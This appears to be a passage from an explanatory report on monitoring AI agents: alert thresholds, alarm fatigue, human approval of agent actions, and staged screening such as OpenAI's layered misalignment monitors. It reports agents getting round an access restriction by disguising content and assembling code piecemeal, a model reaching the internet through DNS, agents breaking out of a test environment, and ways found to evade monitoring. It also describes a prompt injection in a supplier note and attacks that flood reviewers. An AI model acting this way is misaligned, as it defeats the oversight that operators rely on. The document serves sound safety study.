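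The garden shop's agent normally issues 15 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose it becomes slightly too generous and the average rises to 18. A rule that flags any day with more than 24 refunds gives a false alert about once every 740 days, but takes 44 days on average to catch this change. A CUSUM with a threshold of 6.6 gives false alerts no more often and catches the change in about 13 days on average. Eight days in a row with 19 refunds each would trigger it, although none of those days is unusual on its own.

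Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules for detecting such changes that are optimal in a limiting sense. For CUSUM, a standard approximation when false alerts are rare is

average delay ≈ ln(T) / I

The average delay before an alert is about ln(T) / I steps, where T is the average number of steps between false alerts and I is the average evidence each step provides after the change, often called the information per step. A shift of d standard deviations gives I = d² / 2, which is 0.5 for a shift of one. With one false alert per 10,000 steps, the delay is 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 steps. With one per million, it is 13.8 / 0.5, or about 28. Making false alerts 100 times rarer therefore adds only about 9 steps. A more precise approximation gives delays of about 15 and 24 steps, with the same difference.

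This is a much better trade-off than in the million-session table, where making false positives 100 times rarer reduced recall from 95% to 70%. But it works only if the problem lasts long enough and the steps are short. Nine more steps take very little time for a probe that scores every token, but four and a half hours for a monitor that runs every 30 minutes.

Some attacks are over too quickly for this. Pramod and colleagues count a monitor's first flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that achieves the attacker's goal. In their tests, the median length of this window was two messages for prompt injections and ten for requests that a user had split into innocent-looking pieces. A CUSUM with one false alert per 10,000 would react within two messages only if the attack shifted the score by about three standard deviations, and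 within ten only if the shift was about 1.4. All the monitors they tested were poor at placing the first flag inside the window for the split requests, even though the better ones had an AUROC of 0.95 on them.

When the lead time is known, it makes sense to set the acceptable delay first. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, notes that most research fixes how often false alerts may happen and tries to minimise the delay. The paper also considers fixing the delay and minimising false alerts. If an operator needs an alert within 10 steps of a one-standard-deviation shift, the approximation gives ln(T) = 5, so the operator would have to accept a false alert about every 150 steps.

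### Thresholds with a guarantee

So far the thresholds have relied on known bell curves. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, especially at the extremes, where the threshold has to be. Conformal calibration avoids the problem by ranking a new score among the scores of known harmless cases. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use the formula

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of harmless calibration cases, and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new case. The value p measures the new case's rank, not the probability of a real problem. The monitor raises an alert when p is no greater than the target false positive rate. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, it flags a new case if at most nine of them score at least as high. A harmless new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance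 of being in the top ten, whatever the distribution of scores.

Bista and colleagues tried this on public collections of phishing, spam and ordinary emails, with a target of 1%. They compared it with the usual method of choosing a threshold on one set of labelled emails and hoping it carries over to the next. They trained a small language model, BERT, for the task and gave two general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, only instructions to rate each email.

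| Model | Usual threshold: recall | Usual threshold: false positives | Calibrated: recall | Calibrated: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Calibration kept all three models under 1% false positives, but GPT-4o lost more than a third of its recall. It gave the whole collection only 10 different scores, so moving the threshold by one score reclassified many emails. Averaging three varied GPT-4o ratings for each email produced 105 different scores, and recall rose to 73.2% with 0.5% false positives. Coarse scores can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that, with false alerts limited to 10%, a monitor for agent failures raised no alerts in 25 of 48 test runs. Too many successful sessions had reached the highest risk level,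 so any threshold that flagged sessions would have exceeded the limit.

The conformal guarantee holds on average, so an unlucky set of calibration cases can still give too many false positives. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a stronger guarantee that holds for all but a small share of possible calibration sets. The stronger guarantee generally needs more data and a stricter threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest of n harmless scores. The false positive rate exceeds 5% only if all n scores miss the top 5% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5% requires 59 independent harmless cases. For a rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives about 30,000 cases.

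The company could draw 30,000 sessions at random from its traffic, since nearly all of them would be harmless. But there is a 26% chance that at least one contains a serious problem. If that session had the highest score in the sample, its score would become the threshold, and the monitor would miss any later problem with a lower score. People should review at least the few highest-scoring calibration sessions, which takes little time.

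The guarantee also has to cover the whole unit that the operator reviews, such as a session, because false flags add up across steps. In Gao's example, a 5% false-flag rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false flag over ten steps if the errors are independent. One solution is to calibrate on the highest score in each session, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for AI models that control robots.

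Simple thresholds calibrated for whole sequences can do well. Schirmer and colleagues compared such a threshold with more elaborate statistical tests for monitoring mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The threshold kept false alerts within the limit. In the mathematics, it caught errors about halfway through the solution, much earlier than the other tests, but it caught fewer of them. The choice of signal mattered more than the calibration. With a false alert rate of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used a model trained to check each step, but only about half when they used the solving model's own confidence.

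### When behaviour drifts

All these guarantees assume that new harmless cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating BERT on ordinary emails from one collection and testing it on another. The false positive rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. They also show that such a shift can raise the false positive rate to at most the target plus ε, where ε is the largest possible difference in the share of cases that the two distributions put in any one group.

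When the target false positive rate is very low, even a very small shift in harmless activity can greatly increase false alerts. Suppose the company calibrates its monitor for 0.01% false positives and then releases a feature that accounts for 0.1% of harmless sessions, all of which score high enough to trigger an alert. False alerts rise from about 100 a day to about 1,100. CUSUM is also sensitive to a shift in the baseline. Suppose it is set to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, with one false alert per 10,000 steps. If a harmless change raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the accumulated evidence no longer tends to fall back towards zero, and the monitor gives a false alert about every 75 steps.

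A mismatch can also appear when the monitor and its threshold stay the same. In Gao's prompt-injection test, 100 harmless cases supported an upper limit of about 9% on the false positive rate, with 95% confidence. On new tasks, one probe's false positive rate was 18.7%, or 14 out of 75 cases. The chance of at least 14 false positives would have been below 0.2% if the new tasks had matched the old ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another paper on robots, acknowledges that its guarantee holds only approximately on tasks that were absent from the calibration data, and that calibrating on familiar tasks is standard practice in its field. An agent that people use for new kinds of work will always face tasks that were absent from the calibration data.

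Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating with fresh harmless cases whenever the scoring model changes. Recalibrating also makes sense after a change to the agent or its tools. But each new set of cases needs checking, because it may include gradual misbehaviour.

A team can also monitor the false positive rate. If it tests for an increase every day, it will eventually get a false alarm by chance, unless the test allows for repeated checking. One such test raises an alarm when a measure of evidence, which starts at 1, reaches 20. If the error rate is still within its limit, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. In simulations in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), the median delay before an alarm was 687 steps when the error rate was 15 percentage points too high. When it was 2 points too high, the median was 5,076 steps, and only 31% of the runs raised an alarm.

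A team that tracks only false positives could miss a fall in recall. Suppose the company's agents learn to hide their misbehaviour, so that the monitor catches one serious problem a day instead of seven. The false positive rate stays at its target of 0.01%, and the number of alerts drops from 107 a day to 101, which is within the normal daily variation of about 10.

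## What alerts cost the people who handle them

The burden on operators depends on how many alerts they get, how long each one takes, how much the alerts interrupt other work, and how hard it is to judge whether the problem is real.

The time needed to handle alerts is the number of alerts multiplied by the minutes each one takes. At its loosest threshold, the company with a million agent sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious problem, gets about 10,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, these take about 3,333 hours to handle, or 417 people working eight-hour days. At the threshold of 3.72, the company gets 107 alerts a day, which take about 36 hours, or 5 people.

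Five people are still too few if the agents run day and night. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 107 alerts arrive at about 4.5 an hour. One person clears three an hour, so two people have to be on duty at all times. That makes 42 eight-hour shifts a week, which takes nine people working up to five shifts each, not allowing for illness or holidays.

Interruptions take up time that a log of reviews doesn't show. Suppose Dana is writing the garden shop's seed order when an alert arrives. She spends three minutes on the alert and another five finding her place again, so ten alerts a day take 80 minutes instead of 30. She could read them all at four o'clock, but by then a mistaken refund from the morning would be hard to reverse. People whose only job is to answer alerts have less of this problem, or none. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must explicitly assign oversight to designated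 people trained for it.

Difficult alerts take longer and also lead to more wrong decisions, which don't appear in any staffing calculation.

### Time spent in the queue

An alert that takes 20 minutes to review can wait for hours first. For one responder who clears 3 alerts an hour, the simple queue model gives a mean time from alert to resolution of 1 / (3 − a) hours, where a is again the number of arrivals an hour. With 2 arrivals an hour, the responder is busy 67% of the time and the mean is 1 hour. With 2.9, the responder is busy 97% of the time, which a manager might mistake for good staffing, and the mean is 10 hours.

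The mean time to resolution, W, also doesn't show how many alerts miss their deadline. In this model, the share of alerts still unresolved after t hours is e^(−t/W). If the lead time is one hour, 37% of alerts miss the deadline when 2 arrive per hour, and 90% miss it when 2.9 arrive per hour.

People resolve alerts faster when they share a queue. If the company's two people on duty each take half of the 4.5 alerts an hour, the mean time to resolution is about 78 minutes. If both take the next alert from a single list, it drops to about 45 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. They resolve real problems even sooner if they take the highest-scoring alerts first, since most of the alerts that then wait longer are false.

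### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed targets late in their watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

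A long run of false alerts brings back this kind of watching, which alerts are supposed to spare people. At the company's loosest threshold, 417 people handle alerts that include 9.5 real problems a day, so each person sees a real one about once in 44 working days, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had a signal every few minutes.

People also adjust how often they respond to alarms according to how often the alarms are right. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all of them or to none. Matching works badly when people can't tell which alarms are real. If a quarter of the alarms are real and someone answers a quarter of them, they will catch only a quarter of the real problems.

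The table applies this to the company's four thresholds. It assumes that operators answer a share of alerts equal to the precision and choose them at random.

| Threshold | Alerts a day | Precision | Real problems flagged | Real problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 9.5 | 0.01 |
| 3.09 | 1,008 | 0.8% | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| 3.72 | 107 | 6.5% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 4.26 | 15 | 35% | 5.3 | 1.9 |

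The strictest threshold now does best, although it flags the fewest real problems. Operators who can investigate an alert before deciding would do better than this, and nobody should expect exact matching at a precision of 0.09%. Still, the cost rule for choosing a threshold assumes someone properly reviews every alert, and the best threshold can change completely if they don't.

Repeated false alarms also make people respond more slowly. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how response time depends on precision, which they call positive predictive value. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence of this effect.

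Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed problems reduce reliance. After a miss, an operator goes back to checking the logs by hand, so the monitor no longer saves time. A stricter alert threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more problems, so it gives operators more reason to act on each alert and less reason to relax between them.

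An aid can be so unreliable that people would do better without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts that point at about 75% reliability, citing Wickens and Dixon's work among others, and adds that people may keep depending on aids that are less reliable than that. The figure isn't a hard limit, since an alarm system that was right only 69% of the time still helped volunteers in another laboratory experiment, though they had to pay closer attention and did worse at a second task.

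In this research, reliability is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, which is very different from precision when problems are rare. The company's monitor at 3.72 is right about 99.99% of the time, yet 93.5% of its alerts are false. Passing the 75% mark is therefore almost no evidence that operators will find the alerts worth answering.

### Hospitals, refineries and railways

Intensive care units have the best records of alarms in daily use. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients over 31 days, a total of 2,558,760. The hospital had set the monitors to sound only for alarms it considered clinically important, but 381,560 still sounded, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

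Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Drew and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so the precision was about 11%. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow heartbeat. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false, and reports that nurses ignore alarms or turn them off.

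Even a true alarm often needed no action. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

A few fixable causes produced many of the alarms. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked, largely because the heartbeat signal was weak in most of the sensor readings, though one was strong enough to use. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted its settings for a known, continuing condition. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. Better settings could have prevented many of these alarms without making the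 monitors less sensitive for other patients.

Operators at process plants have to cope with alarms that arrive at once. In July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. If they split the alarms evenly, they had about five seconds for each.

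Adding an alarm to an old control panel meant finding space for a light and running a wire to it. Digital control systems needed neither, so engineers began to put alarms on almost everything. The industry responded with guidance on which alarms to keep, first in the British guideline EEMUA 191 and later in the American standard ISA 18.2 and the international IEC 62682. Under ISA 18.2, an alarm indicates a condition that requires a timely response, so a message that needs no response belongs in a log. EEMUA 191 treats an average of up to one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable. An AI operator who spends 20 minutes on each alert would fall behind even at half that rate.

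Too many alerts can also hide a fault that the equipment has correctly detected. Before a fatal collision on the Washington Metro in 2009, the train control system generated about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits. One such circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that so many alerts would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

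### What carries over to AI

The habit of adding alarms because it is easy probably carries over to AI monitoring. A team can widen what a language-model monitor looks for by adding a sentence to its instructions, which creates more work for the people who answer the alerts. AI alerts may also come mostly from a few sources, such as one badly configured training environment. Fixing or muting those sources would then help more than changing the overall alert threshold.

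Checking an alert can be harder for an AI operator than for a nurse, because a nurse can look at the patient while the operator may have to read a transcript. A 100,000-token agent session is around 75,000 words, which takes five hours to read at 250 words a minute. In twenty minutes an operator could read about 7% of it, so the monitor has to identify which part to read.

Trained people also mostly agree about heart alarms. Pairs of Drew's annotators, who had taken a ten-week course, agreed on 95% of a sample. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three versions of a language model sort 125 actions by a programming agent into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. The version told to be cautious classified 45 of them as safe, and the one told to be pragmatic classified 87 as safe. These were models told to take different attitudes, so the gap doesn't measure how often real reviewers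 would disagree. It does suggest that many disputes about agents are about how much risk to accept, and more training in reading transcripts won't settle those.

Experience may also help operators less than it helps nurses. A nurse's sense of a normal heartbeat stays useful for a whole career, but an operator who has learned how one model normally behaves may have to start again with the next. Nurses also usually find out soon whether an alarm was real, while an operator who dismisses an alert about subtle sabotage may never find out.

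### People reviewing what agents do

The most direct evidence comes from people who approve or reject an agent's actions one at a time. Like people who handle alerts, they have to spot a rare bad action among many ordinary ones, although an approval prompt often appears because of the type of action and not because anything looks suspicious.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its programming agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

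Using both the testers and the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers rejected just six of the 116 commands that the check had allowed. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers may also have been careless because they had no real code to lose. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

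Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The rejection rate for the plans Claude presents before it starts work is more informative, at 39%. People evidently read what an agent proposes when they get one substantial question instead of a hundred small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

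Even careful reviewers need the right evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

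They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
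| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers did better with more information but took longer. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, reviewers did 8 percentage points better than with the full log, but the interval ran from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

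These volunteers knew they were looking for harmful requests, and half the requests were harmful. Even with the best display, they approved a quarter of the harmful ones and rejected 14% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 99.5% of their rejections would be mistakes.

The wording of an approval prompt can also mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

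### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers evidence that alarm fatigue isn't the whole problem and that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to solve it. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

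One group of people approved or rejected all 18 actions, seven of which were excessive. They took about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per action, and approved 40% of the excessive actions. For a second group, a model handled eight of the ordinary actions and sent the other ten to people, including all seven excessive ones. This raised the share of prompts that pointed to a real problem from 39% to 70%, but the second group approved 46% of the excessive actions.

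A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their rules determined which prompts they saw, so the comparison with the other groups is imperfect, but they had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Perhaps they felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing the rules.

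Eighteen actions are too few to wear anyone out, so the results don't rule out fatigue over a long shift. Many of the excessive actions were also mild, and some people may have welcomed them. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. The results still show that a prompt with high precision can fail if it lacks an explanation of why the action might be a problem.

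*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approving individual actions as "already showing strain" and mentions reviewing whole plans as one alternative. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which agents secretly pursue a harmful goal, human readers were worse than model monitors at detecting this.

### When false alerts are cheap to dismiss

Defenders of sensitive monitors answer much of this well by arguing that the number of false alerts matters only if each takes a long time, and that most are obvious at a glance. If Dana gets an alert about refunds during a hose recall, she knows the cause and dismisses it in two seconds. The median time for the short description in Hossain's experiment was 16 seconds. At that rate, the company's 10,000 alerts would take about 45 hours and require six people rather than 417.

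But quick reviews also miss real problems. If the company's six quick reviewers do as well as Hossain's volunteers did with the short description, they stop 45% of the 9.5 real problems among the 10,000 alerts, or about 4.3 a day. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 1.3 a day. With the stricter threshold, five reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 107 alerts. If they do only as well as the volunteers with the best display, who stopped 76%, they stop about 5.3 of the seven real problems, which is more than the six quick reviewers stop in either case.

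These rates come from different tasks, and the comparison could reverse if people caught more than 56% of real problems with a quick look. That is plausible when harmless and harmful cases look clearly different, as with the hose recall. It is much less plausible for the auditor's file, where the request looks the same whether the case is harmless or harmful.

Dismissing one alert may also make the next one harder to judge. Turan modelled a reviewer who judges the first C actions perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through in a simulation with the 125 agent actions.

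| Actions reviewed before fatigue (C) | Best share to send for review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was always worse than reviewing about two thirds, but this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which no one has measured for people reviewing agents. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with the assumption but doesn't establish the curve's shape. The misses are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions that the automated guard scored badly.

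An attacker could exploit such a reviewer. In the simulation, a guard that sent most routine actions for review let a malicious action through 40% of the time when it came after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that sent only about a quarter of them, no attack succeeded until roughly 100 harmless actions had come first. Turan notes that flooding analysts to hide an intrusion is an established attack in computer security. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect similar attacks on people who approve agents' actions, including harmless-looking summaries that play on their trust in automation.

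*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep reviewers alert, such as moving them between tasks and planting known errors to check whether they notice. Planted errors would also make real ones seem more likely. If one in 50 of the company's alerts were a test, the workload would grow by 2%. Someone reviewing 24 alerts a day would then see a test about every two days, compared with a genuine problem every couple of months.

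False alarms can be fairly common without using up anyone's attention if no person has to dismiss them. Anthropic says that when its automated check wrongly blocks a harmless action, Claude usually finds another way to do the task, so the mistake only adds a single retry. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

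## Screening in stages before a person is called

A second monitor can dismiss many false alerts before they reach a person. In staged screening, each monitor passes only the cases it flags to the next, so the slower monitors that cost more to run review few cases and people review even fewer.

### Two monitors in a row

The company with a million agent sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious problem, could choose between 10,009 alerts that included 9.5 real problems and 107 alerts that included 7. Suppose its monitor is an activation probe, and the company keeps the loose threshold, which gives 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A language model then reads the transcripts of the flagged sessions, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on those sessions.

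| | Sessions left | Real problems | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the probe | 10,009 | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| After the language model | 109 | 8.6 | 100 |

Reviewers get about as many alerts as they would with the strict threshold, but 8.6 a day are real instead of 7. If they stop 76% of the real problems they receive, as Hossain's volunteers did with the best display, they stop 6.5 a day instead of 5.3.

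The overall rates are products:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The second monitor's rates, r₂ and f₂, are calculated only over the sessions that the first monitor flagged. Here the overall recall is 85.5% and the false positive rate is 0.01%. Adding the language model made false positives 100 times rarer and reduced recall by only a tenth.

Recall falls as a company adds stages, because a later stage can't recover a session that an earlier one dropped. If each of four stages has 95% recall, together they catch only 81% of real problems. It therefore makes sense to tune the early stages for recall and let the later ones filter out most of the false positives.

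The second monitor helps because it uses new evidence. Applying a stricter threshold to the same probe score would give the same result as using that threshold from the start. If the language model read all one million sessions and an alert required both it and the probe to agree, the same 109 alerts would result, but the model would have to read about 100 times as much.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

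The language model receives only sessions that the probe has flagged, so its accuracy on ordinary sessions may not predict its accuracy here. Of the 9.5 real problems that the probe flags, 7 score above the strict threshold and would reach people even without the language model. Any improvement has to come from the other 2.5, which show weaker signs of trouble. If the language model catches 90% of the 7 clear cases but only half of the 2.5 weaker ones, about 7.6 real problems reach people. If it catches only 28% of the weaker ones, the total is 7, the same as without the second stage.

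The two monitors can also share false positives. Many harmless sessions that the probe flags will be unusual, such as an authorised security test full of real attack commands, and the language model may flag them too. If its false positive rate on these sessions is 10% instead of 1%, people get about 1,009 alerts, 8.6 of them real. The probe alone does almost as well at a threshold of 3.09, with 1,008 alerts, 8.5 of them real. A team should therefore test the second monitor on sessions that the first has flagged.

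### One automated stage in March 2026

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had a single automated stage in March 2026. Tarre reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave suspicious ones a category and severity level, and sent them to people. In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did and wrote. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

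False alerts at the moderate level were rare enough for people to handle. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, less than half of one person's working time over five months.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in real work. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not, but employees can report only what they notice. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

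The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor had a 90% chance of catching each case of scheming, two cases would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one alert. If it had only a 1% chance, 69 cases would have had about a 50% chance of producing none. Both calculations assume that the monitor catches or misses each case independently.

The moderate alerts were still useful. In one session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and looked for ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

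### Four automated layers in October 2026

By October, OpenAI had added stages before and after the reviewing model and extended the system to training and evaluations. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the system, describes four automated layers followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means more false alarms. OpenAI isn't sure the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer, according to Diario TI. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes, which NDTV Profit attributes to the probes' sensitivity. Presumably they would flag so much of this activity that the next layer would have to read most of it anyway.

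Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

Layer 2 is an agent that investigates the cases the reviewing model flags. It can read the suspect agent's transcripts in full, check what an evaluation was meant to test, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

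Layer 3 covers sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. It compares the transcripts with network logs, other system records and information from past incidents to determine whether to alert a person about a security problem. For workloads without this layer, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

Suppose an agent copies a password file during a security test, and the reviewing model flags the copy as unauthorised access. The investigating agent finds that the test's goal was to obtain a password file, so the alert looks false. But the network logs show that the file came from a machine outside the test, so the system alerts a person. The logs help only if the investigating agent passes the case on despite finding an innocent explanation.

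OpenAI's main example of its monitors catching a problem during live training is the September breach. According to Diario TI, the model reached the internet through DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. The monitors detected this while the run was still under way, which is good evidence that the system can find a real problem in time. But one success isn't enough to estimate what share of real problems the system catches.

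### What the random sample adds

The random sample can catch problems that the probe misses, but only slowly. At the invented company, the probe misses one problem every two days on average. If the company sends the language model a random 5% of the sessions that the probe let through, and the model still has 90% recall, it finds one of these problems about every 44 days.

The sample also contains about 49,500 sessions a day. With a false positive rate of 1%, the language model would send people another 495 false alerts a day, more than four times as many alerts as they already get. A third stage with the same false positive rate would reduce these to about five. The sample is therefore most useful for estimating what the probe misses, and nobody needs to be interrupted with its results.

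### Sessions that no monitor reads

A monitor can catch problems only in the sessions it receives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that the incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran without switching on its misalignment monitors.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outsiders examined OpenAI's system as it stood on or before 21 July. One worked for METR, an AI safety research group, and the other for Redwood Research. They had access to OpenAI's code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system could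 monitor 75% to 94% of what internal agents did when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. They also found ways for agents to get around the monitoring, but OpenAI says it has fixed these problems.

Coverage of the coding agents was much higher. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, cites METR's figure of 99.2% of internal Codex traffic. In March, OpenAI had put the unmonitored share of its coding traffic at less than 0.1%, though the two figures may be based on different traffic.

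Multiplying the overall recall by the share of problems that occur in monitored sessions accounts for coverage. If the invented company monitored only 75% of its sessions and problems were spread evenly, its two-stage system would pass on 6.4 real problems a day, while one strict monitor covering every session would catch 7. In that case, extending coverage could help more than adding another stage.

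OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July. By late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to Diario TI. In November OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments in which its frontier models use tools.

### The cost in computing

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. At that rate, monitoring a training run that used 10,000 chips to generate attempts would take the equivalent of about 2,000 more chips. Help Net Security reports that the amount of extra computing varies between training and evaluation workloads.

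Staging reduces the computing that monitoring needs, mainly by limiting how much the language models read. Suppose that reading a session takes 40% as much computing as producing it, and that the probe uses a negligible amount. Reading every session would then add 40%. Reading only the 1% that the probe flags would add 0.4%, and also reading a random 5% of the rest would add about another 2%.

If half of the activity skipped the probe and went straight to the language model, the average would rise to about 21%. The shares are invented, but they show how a system can have an overhead close to OpenAI's estimate even if its probes use very little computing. They also show that the random sample can use several times as much computing as the sessions the probe flags.

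### Screening at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

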